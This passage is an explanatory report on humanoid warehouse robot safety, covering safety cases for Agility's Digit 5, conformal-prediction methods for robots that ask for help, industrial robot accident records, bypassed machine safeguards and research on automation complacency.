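| The sensors detect anyone within the separation distance | Staged encounters, reported by posture and lighting | A posture or type of clothing that nobody tested |
| The robot stops before it reaches them | Stopping times measured at full load and at each point of a step | A wet floor |
| If it falls, it lands where nobody is standing | Fall tests and a marked exclusion area | A fall that reaches beyond the marks |
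| One fault cannot disable both detection and stopping | Fault analysis and injected faults | A shared power supply |
| Conditions stay as tested | Software checks, expiry dates and near-miss reports | An update that nobody retested |

All five claims have to hold. An approver who cannot follow the mathematics of the stopping tests can still look for the weakest claim and ask about it. For a humanoid today, the weakest is probably the third, because no standard yet defines an acceptable fall.

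Safety cases have a weakness: the people who write them usually want the robot to be released. An engineer who has spent two years on a robot may collect 40 pieces of evidence that it detects people and never look for the jacket that stops it from detecting them. The right-hand column helps only if somebody tries to fill it, and that job should go to a reviewer who gains nothing from the release.

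Velagapudi told TecnoAndroid that the NVIDIA computer is part of the safety case Agility is still building for Digit 5. NVIDIA lists TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, among the assessment agencies involved with its robot-safety platform. A favourable assessment of the platform would support Agility's case, but a network running on a sound computer can still fail to detect people.

Customers have some leverage here. Agility Robotics says its orders for Digit 5 depend on "certain contractual milestones", which it does not describe. A buyer could require, as one of those milestones, a complete safety case and the right to show it to a reviewer of the buyer's choice.

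### Who assessed Digit, and what did they check?

Agility also says Digit has passed an independent assessment on a customer's line. The claim appears to have a real basis, but the assessment is less relevant to removing barriers than a reader of the Digit 5 announcement might think.

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* attributes the assessment to a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL), a private laboratory that OSHA recognises as competent to test products, but does not name the laboratory. Agility therefore calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset". This is an overstatement, because OSHA recognises the laboratory, not the robot.

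The site was an online retailer's fulfilment centre. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* dates the audit to November 2025 and says the robot was moving totes at the time. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler* identifies the robot as Digit 4, but a second article by TecnoAndroid identifies it as Digit 5. Clubic is almost certainly right, because Agility describes the audit as a milestone on which Digit 5 builds, and Digit 5 was unveiled ten months after the audit date given in the tracker.

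The criteria the laboratory used to assess Digit are less clear. Agility Robotics says in *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* (2025) that the audit included on-site checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. The company also lists six standards, including ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, but says only that it built Digit to comply with them, not that the laboratory tested Digit against each one. The Digit 5 announcement refers to industrial safety standards administered by OSHA, but the six on Agility's list are voluntary standards from other bodies, although following them can help an employer meet its general duty under American law.

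Agility does not mention a barrier in either of its accounts of the audit, but every deployed Digit has worked behind one, so the laboratory most likely assessed a robot that people could not reach. If so, passing the audit would show that the whole installation, including the barrier, was acceptable at that site, but not that the robot could detect a person and stop in time.

Agility Robotics argues that passing such an evaluation proves Digit is ready for real-world applications, but it also acknowledges that these evaluations are specific to a site, so a pass at one site doesn't prove that Digit is ready for others. A customer should ask for the full report, including the laboratory's name, the software version and any conditions the laboratory attached. For Digit 5, the customer needs a new assessment, done without the barrier and with people in the aisle. The CE mark that Agility expects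 to put on Digit 5 in Europe would not replace that assessment, because manufacturers apply the mark to most machines on their own authority.

### How can a robot report that it is unsure?

A robot will meet situations that nobody tested, however good the evidence before release. It would help if the robot could recognise them and ask a person. A learned system usually produces a confidence score, but the raw score can be misleading, since a network may assign 90% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these scores into a rule with a known error rate.

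Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's next action. In one example, a person asks the robot to put a bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl the person means if it is unsure, but it should not ask about everything.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses the same method when something blocks its aisle, and its engineers accept a 20% error rate to keep the arithmetic small:

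1. The language model proposes several actions, such as waiting, going around and turning back, and gives each a probability. KnowNo also adds an option for "none of these".
2. The engineers collect nine past situations and label the correct action in each. They note the probability that the model gave to that action: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20.
3. They multiply the number of situations plus one by the success rate they want, and round up if necessary. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-highest probability, 0.35, becomes the threshold.
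4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.35.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

A trolley blocks the aisle, and the model assigns 0.48 to waiting, 0.40 to going around and 0.12 to turning back. Waiting and going around both pass the threshold, so the robot asks the supervisor. Later, a picker stands in the way, and the model assigns 0.85 to waiting. Only waiting passes the threshold this time, so the robot waits without asking.

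If the new situation is of the same kind as the nine old ones, the probability that the model gives to the new situation's correct action is equally likely to take any of the ten places when it is ranked with the other nine. Eight of those places are at or above the threshold. The correct action therefore stays on the list at least 80% of the time, however inaccurate the model's probabilities are, though the robot has to ask for help more often if the model is poor.

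This guarantee is useful but narrower than it sounds. The 80% figure is an average over possible sets of past situations, and with only nine past situations there is about a one-in-five chance that the true figure is below 70%. It is also an average over the situations the robot meets. The robot could keep the correct action on its list 83% of the time in ordinary scenes but only 23% of the time when someone is lying on the floor, and the overall figure would still be 80% if such scenes made up 5% of the total. The guarantee also assumes that the person who answers chooses correctly, and it covers only the choice of action, not how well the robot carries it out.

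As with operating hours, the number of labelled situations engineers need grows as the promised error rate falls. To promise an error rate of 1% with a useful threshold, they need at least 99, and for one in a million they need at least 999,999. KnowNo is a good way to decide when a robot should ask about a bowl or a trolley, but it cannot provide the reliability that a protective stop requires.

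### Can a robot tell that it is failing?

KnowNo checks a decision before the robot acts. Other researchers monitor the action, so that the robot can stop or ask for help when a movement starts to go wrong. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a failure detector only on successful runs, since nobody can collect every possible failure in advance. As the robot moves, the detector scores how unusual the camera images and planned movements are, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction.

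Because the threshold comes from successful runs, the guarantee applies only to false alarms. With a 5% setting, at most about 5% of successful runs should trigger one, so a robot that makes 400 successful trips a day could raise 20 a day. The setting does not determine what share of failures the detector catches, which engineers can learn only by making the robot fail.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) did use failures in *SAFE*, which trains a detector for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The detector reads the network's internal signals and learns which patterns tend to come before a failure. They tested it on tasks missing from its training, and it did better than the alternatives they tried. Detecting failures on new tasks matters for a robot like Digit 5, whose maker plans to keep adding skills. A later alarm tends to be more accurate because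 it draws on more of the run, but by then the robot may already have dropped its load.

Long and colleagues' 2026 check on whether a humanoid can stop upright detects 96% of failures but also raises many false alarms. If their figures all describe the same simulated cases, 36 out of 1,000 stops would fail, and the check would catch about 35 of them. It would also send the robot into a controlled fall about 330 times when it could have stayed on its feet. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine, because real failures are much rarer than successful stops.

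Mostly false alarms may be acceptable if each alarm makes the robot slow down. If each alarm goes to a supervisor instead, most of her checks will find nothing wrong, and how people respond to that is a separate question. Detectors built to catch task failures are also not designed to catch safety problems. A robot can deliver a bin successfully but hit someone's elbow on the way, and its images and movements might not look unusual.

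### Why the guarantee fails on a different floor

Conformal prediction assumes that new situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. More exactly, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how likely they are. Moving a robot to another building breaks this assumption, and a change of season or a new kind of packaging can break it too.

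Suppose the nine situations in the warehouse example came from the day shift, and at night the lighting is so poor that the model gives the correct action a probability of at least 0.35 only half the time. The real success rate falls from 80% to 50%, but the robot keeps using the 0.35 threshold. It will make some of its errors without asking anybody for help. For example, if the model mistakes a kneeling electrician for a box and gives "go around" a probability of 0.95, only that action passes the threshold, so the robot proceeds.

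Releasing the robot also changes the situations it encounters. Pickers who learn that it always stops for them may start to walk closer, cut in front of it or reach past its arm. Data from behind plexiglass contain none of this behaviour, so no one could trust thresholds set from Digit 4's hours for Digit 5 in an open aisle, even if the two robots had the same software.

The remedy is to collect new cases on the floor where the robot will work, ideally during the attended stage of its release. The attendant, or an engineer who reviews the recordings, labels what the robot should have done, and the engineers recalculate the threshold. They keep checking a random sample after the attendant leaves. If they set the threshold so that the robot's list would include the correct action in 80 of 100 situations, but it did so in only 60 of 100 sampled, the robot should go back behind its barrier. The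 sample has to include trips on which the robot didn't ask for help and nothing seemed to go wrong, because unnoticed errors happen on those trips.

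## What do accidents show about the decision to enter a cell or restart a robot?

Humanoids have not worked among people long enough to have an accident record, so the evidence comes from older machines, mostly conventional factory robots. Many of the people these robots killed or injured had gone close to them to fix something. A fenced cell becomes a shared workspace when a worker is inside and the robot can move, even if nobody designed it as one.

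### How many people do robots kill and injure?

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, a researcher at the US government's workplace safety institute, NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot played a part. Fixed robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases the robot hit the person while moving under its own power.

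At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Layne could identify the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Such jobs tend to come up without warning, while production is held up. Maintenance was involved in 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and 16 of the 22 afterwards, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so better reporting could explain the increase.

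Layne believes the search missed some deaths. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than the search found over a longer period. The difference may come mainly from how robots were defined for each count, because the census had no separate code for them.

American employers must tell OSHA about any work injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. OSHA tracks deaths separately, according to its *2022 & 2023 Summary of Severe Injury Reports*. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in employers' reports for 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. Sanders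 and colleagues want collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, which a scanner set up to detect a whole person may miss.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) gives the most detailed recent national figures from Asia. It covers 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened during operation, but mostly in what the paper calls abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Few of the accidents seem to have happened during routine production, when the robot was working and people kept their distance.

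Lee and colleagues attribute 148 accidents to people entering or reaching into dangerous places and only 13 to "random operation by others". The second figure may understate how often co-workers start a robot at the wrong moment, because both descriptions fit when a co-worker starts a robot with someone inside the cell, and an investigator may record only the entry. Lee and colleagues also trace many accidents to haste, fatigue and stress, but they inferred these causes afterwards and did not measure them.

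*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers milder injuries. Of its 1,076 claims, 85% involved no more than a week off work. About a fifth of all the claims came from overexertion, such as a back strained while loading parts, and in 202 claims the robot was unpowered. Temporary workers placed in factories made 98 claims, and cleaners made 22. Both groups may know little about a robot's normal movements or its restart procedure.

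| Series | Place and period | What counts | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | US, 2015–2022 | Hospital stays, amputations, lost eyes | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Lee and colleagues | Korea, 2009–2019 | Reported accidents | 369 | Not separated | Not separated |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 | 937 | 64 (75 unclear) |

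### Are people safer with a fence?

Researchers can't use these four studies to compare injury rates for fenced and unfenced robots, because none of them reports how many hours people spent near each kind.

The Ohio study comes closest to isolating collaborative applications. Suresh and colleagues put 815 claims, or 76%, in that category, but they had to judge each one from a description of one to three sentences. They counted tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling as collaborative, which could include a worker loading parts into an ordinary welding cell between cycles. That is not a collaborative application in ISO's sense. ISO's 2016 specification also came near the end of the study period. The 815 claims therefore probably include many from applications not designed for people and robots to share space.

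Suresh and colleagues also recorded whether the robot was in a cage. It was uncaged in 336 claims and caged in 150, and they could not tell in the other 590. Even if the 590 split in the same proportion, comparing injury rates would require knowing how many hours people spent near each kind of robot, and those hours are missing. If people spent equal time near both, the uncaged robots would have more than twice the injury rate. If people spent four times as long near uncaged robots, which is plausible because a fence keeps people away, the uncaged rate would be about 56% of the caged rate.

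Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. Fewer workers or shorter hours could also have reduced claims. The data also leave out most very large employers, because these usually insure themselves. This omission matters because at least 29 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study occurred at employers with more than 100 workers.

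### A restart after two safe cycles

Individual accidents show more clearly than the totals who decided what. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor. OSHA's summary of what followed is available through *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents. The worker adjusted the sensor, then told the robot operator to restart the equipment so that the worker could watch it run and confirm that the problem was fixed. The robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker entered one robot's area, and the robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture for holding parts. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

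The operator released the robot by restarting it, at the request of the worker who died. OSHA does not describe the safeguards, where the worker stood to watch, or what the operator could see, so its account does not show which decision was fatal.

If the worker was still inside the cell, the operator should not have restarted the robots in automatic mode. Running the test in manual mode, with the worker holding an enabling device, would have been safer. If the worker was outside, the restart was reasonable and the fatal decision was to go back in. An interlocked gate or a light curtain in front of each robot should then have stopped the movement.

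Either way, the operator had agreed to a test that the worker would watch, and no device stopped the worker from going further. A padlock on the power supply would have prevented the death, but it would also have prevented the test, because the worker needed to see the robots move. Much troubleshooting requires watching robots move, and workers have to find their own way to do it if the plant doesn't provide a safe one.

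### Behind a closed door

On 5 February 2019, another American worker was troubleshooting a laser. According to OSHA's summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, the worker entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker, rupturing their intestines.

The door switch may have worked correctly, since it cannot detect whether anyone is inside. The worker closed the door from within, perhaps because the laser would not run with it open. Because the worker closed it, the closing door gave no warning of a restart.

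This was also a restart, unless the arm had never stopped, but OSHA does not identify who or what started the arm. A colleague at the control panel may have seen a closed door, assumed the machine was empty and started it. The worker may have started it from inside, or the program may have resumed automatically once the door closed.

A separate reset button outside the door would have prevented an automatic restart, but a colleague could still have pressed it without looking inside. Either a personal lock on the arm's power supply or a sensor that covered the whole interior would have prevented all three. If the laser had its own supply, the worker could have tested it with the arm locked off.

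### Kenji Urada and the skilled die-caster

The best-known early robot death is poorly documented. Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a popular history, says that unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally activated the robot, which was in manual mode. His colleagues did not know how to switch it off.

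If that account is right, Urada restarted the robot himself. He could see it but did not realise he was about to start it. A sensor covering the floor would have stopped the robot however he got in, and an enabling device would have made an accidental start less likely. CDC (1985) mentions two Japanese cases with severe crush injuries but does not confirm the story about the fence.

An American death in July 1984 is better documented. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) describe it in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*. The victim was a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience, and many considered him one of the people most adept at working with the plant's two robots. He went into a robot's work area without shutting off the power, and the back of the robot pinned him against a fixed pole.

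The operator in effect released this robot, without anyone restarting it, by walking into its work area while it could still move. He could presumably see the arm, but CDC found that neither he nor the other workers seemed to have recognised the danger of being crushed against the pole. It also judged the barrier less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry. A full-height fence with an interlocked gate, or a sensor covering the area behind the robot, would probably have saved him. He was skilled with the robot and still died, which is a reason to be careful about letting experienced workers decide for themselves when it is safe to go in.

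### When nobody decides to restart

In some accidents no one seems to have decided to start the robot. Layne describes three more deaths that safety investigators examined. In one, somebody unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck a worker. In another, an injection-moulding machine cycled automatically while a worker was on top of its robot, looking for tools. In the third, a driverless forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

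The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* describes a similar but non-fatal accident in June 2017. A worker entered a cell to adjust some guide rails, and the robot cycled and pinned the worker against a conveyor. OSHA does not say whether anyone had stopped the robot beforehand.

An approval step would have helped in these cases only if it also covered automatic movements. Requiring a supervisor to approve each restart does not protect a worker if the robot is waiting for a sensor signal, because the worker may trigger that signal by clearing the fault.

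The forklift is the most relevant of these machines to a humanoid in an aisle, because both move around the building to do their work. A robot in an open aisle may resume automatically after someone walks past. But a worker who needs to work on the robot, for example to remove debris, must have a way to disable it first. It should then stay disabled until someone deliberately restarts it, even if its sensors detect nobody nearby.

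### How often do people bypass safeguards?

A working interlocked gate protects only people who enter through it. In June 2020 a dairy worker went to clear a jam or adjust part of a palletizer, a machine that stacks goods on pallets. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Caught And Killed In Dairy Palletizer Equipment*, he squeezed through a gap beside the interlocked gate, so the machine kept running and crushed him. OSHA does not call the palletizer a robot, but robot cells use the same kind of gate.

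People also disable safeguards deliberately. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, surveyed nearly 1,000 safety experts for Germany's accident insurers and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), the study found that people had defeated about 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently, on newer machines as well as old ones.

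DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022, reported in its *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*. The 839 respondents, most of them safety specialists, estimated on average that 17.2% of machines had safeguards bypassed only for a particular task and another 10% had them bypassed permanently, for a total of 27.2%. DGUV points out that permanent bypasses are especially dangerous because they also endanger people who do not know about them.

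The two surveys are hard to compare because the first covered metalworking and counted bypassed devices, while the second covered all industries and counted machines with at least one bypassed device. In the second, the average for wood and metalworking was 29.6% of machines. If machines have similar numbers of devices, the share of machines counted this way must be at least as high as the share of devices bypassed, so the figures are consistent with some improvement since 2006. Most respondents (57%) also thought the problem had become less common over the previous decade. But these are estimates from people who chose to take part, often after hearing about the survey at safety events or on social media. They also concern machinery in general, and robots may differ.

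Why people bypass safeguards is clearer than exactly how often they do. When DGUV asked which tasks most often lead people to bypass safeguards, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting, 52% setup and 51% repair. All three usually require a close view of the moving machine. KANBrief reports that people often defeat safeguards because the machine provides no safe way to do such work. DGUV also notes, in describing the 2006 study, that some maintenance was impossible without a bypass. Telling workers to follow the rules will therefore achieve little if the rules prevent them from finding the fault.

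Supervisors often know that safety devices are being bypassed. About 51% of respondents knew of at least one case in which a supervisor knew about a bypass, and only 17% could rule it out. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, reports that firms whose managers tolerated bypassing had more of it, and more accidents as a result. The link was statistically significant, although badly designed machines could lead to both tolerance and accidents. The person who checks that a gate is closed before a restart may therefore already know that its switch no longer works.

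Release at commissioning is also vulnerable to bypassed safeguards. Of the respondents, 21% had known a manufacturer's staff to bypass safeguards on site, mainly during assembly, trial runs and first commissioning. The engineer who signs the release should test the safeguards after the manufacturer's staff have finished, because an earlier test would not reveal a bypass they later left in place.

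Workers may be less likely to bypass sensors than gates. About 45% of respondents said that people often or constantly bypassed movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light curtains, which usually get in the way less. A scanner that stopped a robot for every passer-by would probably lose that advantage, because workers would have a similar reason to disable it.

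### What the accident record leaves out

Even deaths can go unrecorded for years. CDC described the die-caster's death in 1984 as the first documented robot fatality in the United States, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm killed a worker at a car plant and nobody found the body for half an hour. CDC acknowledges in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* that injury data systems have no standard codes for robots and lack detail about how incidents happened, so researchers can often find out what injury a worker suffered but not who started the robot.

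Near misses are mostly missing from accident records. In DGUV's survey, about 27% of respondents knew of at least one near miss that resulted from a bypassed safeguard, and 26% knew of an actual accident. These similar percentages don't show that near misses and accidents are about equally common, because respondents reported only whether they had ever known of a case, and many near misses probably go unnoticed.

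The accident record also leaves out the releases that people refused, so it is a poor guide to how well human approval works. Suppose operators at one group of factories refuse 200 restarts in a year because somebody is still inside the cell, but miss one person, whom the robot injures. At another group, operators restart robots 201 times with somebody inside, and 200 of those people get out of the way in time. Both groups have one injury on record, although the first group's operators prevented 200 of 201 dangerous restarts and the second group's prevented none.

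To tell the two apart, a plant would have to log every refused restart and every manual stop, with the reason, and check a sample against video. The reasons matter because an operator may refuse a restart over a missing part or a low battery, which doesn't show whether anyone checked for people.

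## Do people who work with robots come to rely on them too much?

Accident reports describe the day a robot hurt someone but rarely record how closely people had watched it in the months before. Researchers study how people behave around a machine that usually works by making one fail on purpose and observing who reacts.

Researchers mainly look for automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failure rate warrants. Complacency is one kind of overreliance, or depending on a system more than its reliability justifies, and accepting a robot's wrong advice is another. A supervisor who sends a humanoid down an aisle and turns to her paperwork may be complacent or may be dividing her time sensibly, depending on how often the robot fails.

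### How much watching is enough?

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency share three conditions: a person has the job of monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and therefore misses a failure or reacts too late.

The hard part is deciding how often a supervisor should check the robots. Suppose she has 10 seconds to stop a robot after her screen shows it heading for someone. If she glances at the screen every 40 seconds, she catches one such case in four. If she glances every 10 seconds, she catches them all, but she has to make 270 more glances an hour. At one second each, these take up another 36 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

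If the robot's automatic protection fails once a shift, each additional failure the worker catches takes 48 minutes of looking, which is plainly worth it. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, each additional catch takes 1,000 hours, and the employer would probably do better to buy another scanner. Glancing only once every 40 seconds is therefore complacent in the first case but arguably reasonable in the second.

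Someone who monitors as often as the risk warrants will still miss a few failures, so one miss does not prove complacency. Experimenters therefore compare groups that face the same failure under different conditions. These comparisons show what makes people less watchful, but not always whether they watch less than the risk warrants.

Trust ratings are easier to collect than observations of what workers do, but they are a poor substitute. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses a common definition of trust, the belief that an agent will support a person's goals when the situation is uncertain or leaves the person vulnerable. Researchers usually survey people about their trust after the work is over. According to the paper, such surveys miss changes from moment to moment and may not match what people do. A careful worker can rate a robot highly and still watch it, because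 watching is part of the job.

### Reliable machines and busy operators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the classic experiment in 1993. Forty people completed four 30-minute simulated flight sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

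After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. Presumably, the variation kept people aware that the system could fail. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

The result suggests that competing work matters as much as how reliable the machine has been. A warehouse supervisor with a radio, a screen and 20 robots is closer to the participants who also steered and managed fuel than to those who only monitored. Making the machine less reliable would not solve the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

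Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. They attribute it mainly to where people direct their attention, which is a more useful explanation for an employer than laziness. An experienced supervisor may look at a robot as rarely as a new supervisor does, despite knowing much more about what it can do wrong.

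Long quiet periods make monitoring even harder. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, several studies indicate that people cannot keep their attention at an efficient level for hours. The paper adds that operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error when their systems fail once every 10 million hours.

That failure rate is the lowest in the range for performance level d, which some of Digit's safety functions have. A supervisor who looked after 20 robots for 2,000 hours a year over 40 years would accumulate 1.6 million robot-hours. At one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, she would have about a 15% chance of ever encountering a failure of a given safety function. Her experience would suggest that checking is a waste of time. A detection network may miss people at a much higher rate, but she would learn of those misses only if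 somebody noticed them.

### A heavy robot that moved the wrong way

Flight simulators and screens leave out the physical presence of a robot. Legler and Bullinger (2025), in *How to achieve human-centered automation*, had 48 people work beside a large KUKA industrial arm with no fence between them. The arm brought over a front axle carrier, a heavy car part, and the participant adjusted its height by moving an open palm up or down. Once the arm was still, the participant stuck eight strips of tape to the part. While the participant was within reach, the laser scanners were off and the arm moved at only 250 mm/s.

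Participants believed the robot was reading their gestures, but an experimenter was steering it. In some cycles, the experimenter made the arm jerk in the opposite direction to the participant's palm for about 10 seconds. Participants were told to stop and return to a marked safety zone if anything seemed abnormal, and never to work on the part while the arm was moving.

For half the participants, lights on the arm turned orange during a failure and a display on the wall explained the problem. The other half worked with the lights and display off. Everyone did four five-minute scenarios in random order, with and without failures and with and without time pressure, and encountered four failures in all. Legler and Bullinger counted a failure as disregarded if the participant began attaching tape within 8.5 seconds of the start of joint work, when the arm was still moving.

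Participants who received no feedback disregarded 47% of the failures in the first cycle of a scenario and 42% in the third, compared with 5% and 3% for those who received it. The data are about 14,000 times as likely if the groups differ as if they do not, which is very strong evidence of a difference.

Legler and Bullinger had predicted that feedback would raise trust, but it lowered it. Both groups began with similar ratings on a seven-point scale, 4.92 without feedback and 4.74 with it. After failures, ratings stayed high in the group without feedback but fell in the group with it, to 3.72 in the scenario without time pressure. Legler and Bullinger think feedback lowered trust by drawing attention to the failures, as good feedback about an unreliable machine should.

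Behaviour was linked much less strongly to trust in the robot than to feedback. Among the 24 people without feedback, those who trusted the robot more also tended to disregard more failures, but the correlation was only 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was not statistically significant. With feedback, it was practically zero. Legler and Bullinger also tested whether feedback changed behaviour partly by lowering trust. The data supported this in the scenario with failures and time pressure, but not in the one with failures alone. The evidence therefore supports fitting lights that signal a fault more than trying to adjust workers' trust in the robot.

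Legler and Bullinger conclude that people without feedback probably saw the failures but decided that they did not matter. Participants reported every 10 seconds how pleasant and how tense they felt, and the failures upset both the group with feedback and the group without it. Dismissing a failure would be a different problem from inattention. A person who sees the arm jerk may take it for ordinary clumsiness until an orange light signals a fault.

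Several features of the experiment could have exaggerated this behaviour. The experimenters falsely told participants that their pay depended on speed, which gave them a financial reason to carry on. More than two-thirds of the participants were probably students, and people tend to assume that nothing in a laboratory will hurt them. Other features could have hidden some of the behaviour. Participants had no second task to distract them, and those who kept waving at the arm until it obeyed were counted as having reacted, even though they had been told to retreat. Time pressure had no effect, perhaps because participants hardly felt it.

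The feedback was also more reliable than a real robot's would be, because the experimenters caused the arm's failures and so always knew when it was failing. A real robot can turn its lights orange only for faults that its own software detects. If the software missed a picker, the lights would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a green symbol on an approval screen.

### Does a second check still count?

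Engineers often add a person to check what a machine has already checked. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people check less carefully when a robot has gone first. Psychologists call it social loafing when someone puts less effort into a task shared with other people than into the same task done alone.

The researchers analysed results from 42 students aged 22 to 30, who looked for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board a person examined and for how long. One group worked alone. The other group believed that a robot arm called Panda had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks on the defects it had supposedly found. The arm moved as if it were photographing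 the boards but took no pictures.

Panda's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the pictures, but in the last quarter it left five of 24 defects unmarked. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people who worked after Panda found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered nearly the whole surface of the boards, took their time and described their effort as high. Cymek and her colleagues suggest that people in the Panda group kept moving the mouse but thought less about what it revealed.

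Practice may also explain the difference. By the last quarter, people who worked alone had already practised on 72 unmarked defects, while the other group had not needed to find any. The other group may have been less skilled at spotting defects, or less used to seeing unmarked ones, rather than less willing to try. A plant would miss the same defects either way, but practice on unmarked boards could help with a lack of skill and might do little for a lack of attention.

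The robot was still worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects in the experiment, and the people who followed it found an average of 3.3 of the other five, so together they found about 98%. People who worked alone found 84% of those five, and if they did as well on the rest, they would have found about 81 of the 96. But an engineer who assumed that people check as well after a robot as they do alone would expect the pair to miss 0.8 defects, and they missed 1.7. A safety case should therefore use the detection rate measured when people work with the robot.

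An attendant who watches a robot that has its own scanners is in a similar position, because the scanners check first and are nearly always right. If the attendant becomes less attentive as a result, the two protections are not independent, and multiplying their failure rates understates the chance that both will fail.

Evidence that people loaf when working alongside robots is still mixed. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. Speed and accuracy did not differ between these conditions, although people working with a robot tended to report the least effort. Linda Onnasch, one of Cymek's co-authors, told Gizmodo in *Humans Are More Likely to Slack Off When Working With Robots* that people tend to lose much more motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Research on sustained attention makes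 this plausible, but her own experiment did not test it.

### Following a robot that had already got lost

People can also rely too much on a robot they have no duty to monitor. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a mobile robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used before.

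All 26 participants followed the robot, even though they could have left the way they had come in. The reasoning behind the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at least 89% of similar people would follow it in the same circumstances. Robinette and his colleagues also ran a few smaller tests in which the robot's faults were more obvious. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants still did not go back to the door they knew.

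It is hard to tell how much of this was trust in the robot. The participants were visitors in a building the researchers controlled, and they may have assumed that a university would not put a dangerous robot in charge of an evacuation. Some may have guessed that the fire was not real. But a temporary warehouse worker might similarly assume that management would not put a dangerous humanoid in the aisle, and step too close for it to stop in time.

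### The safety driver in Tempe

A road crash provides better evidence of how complacency develops at work. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

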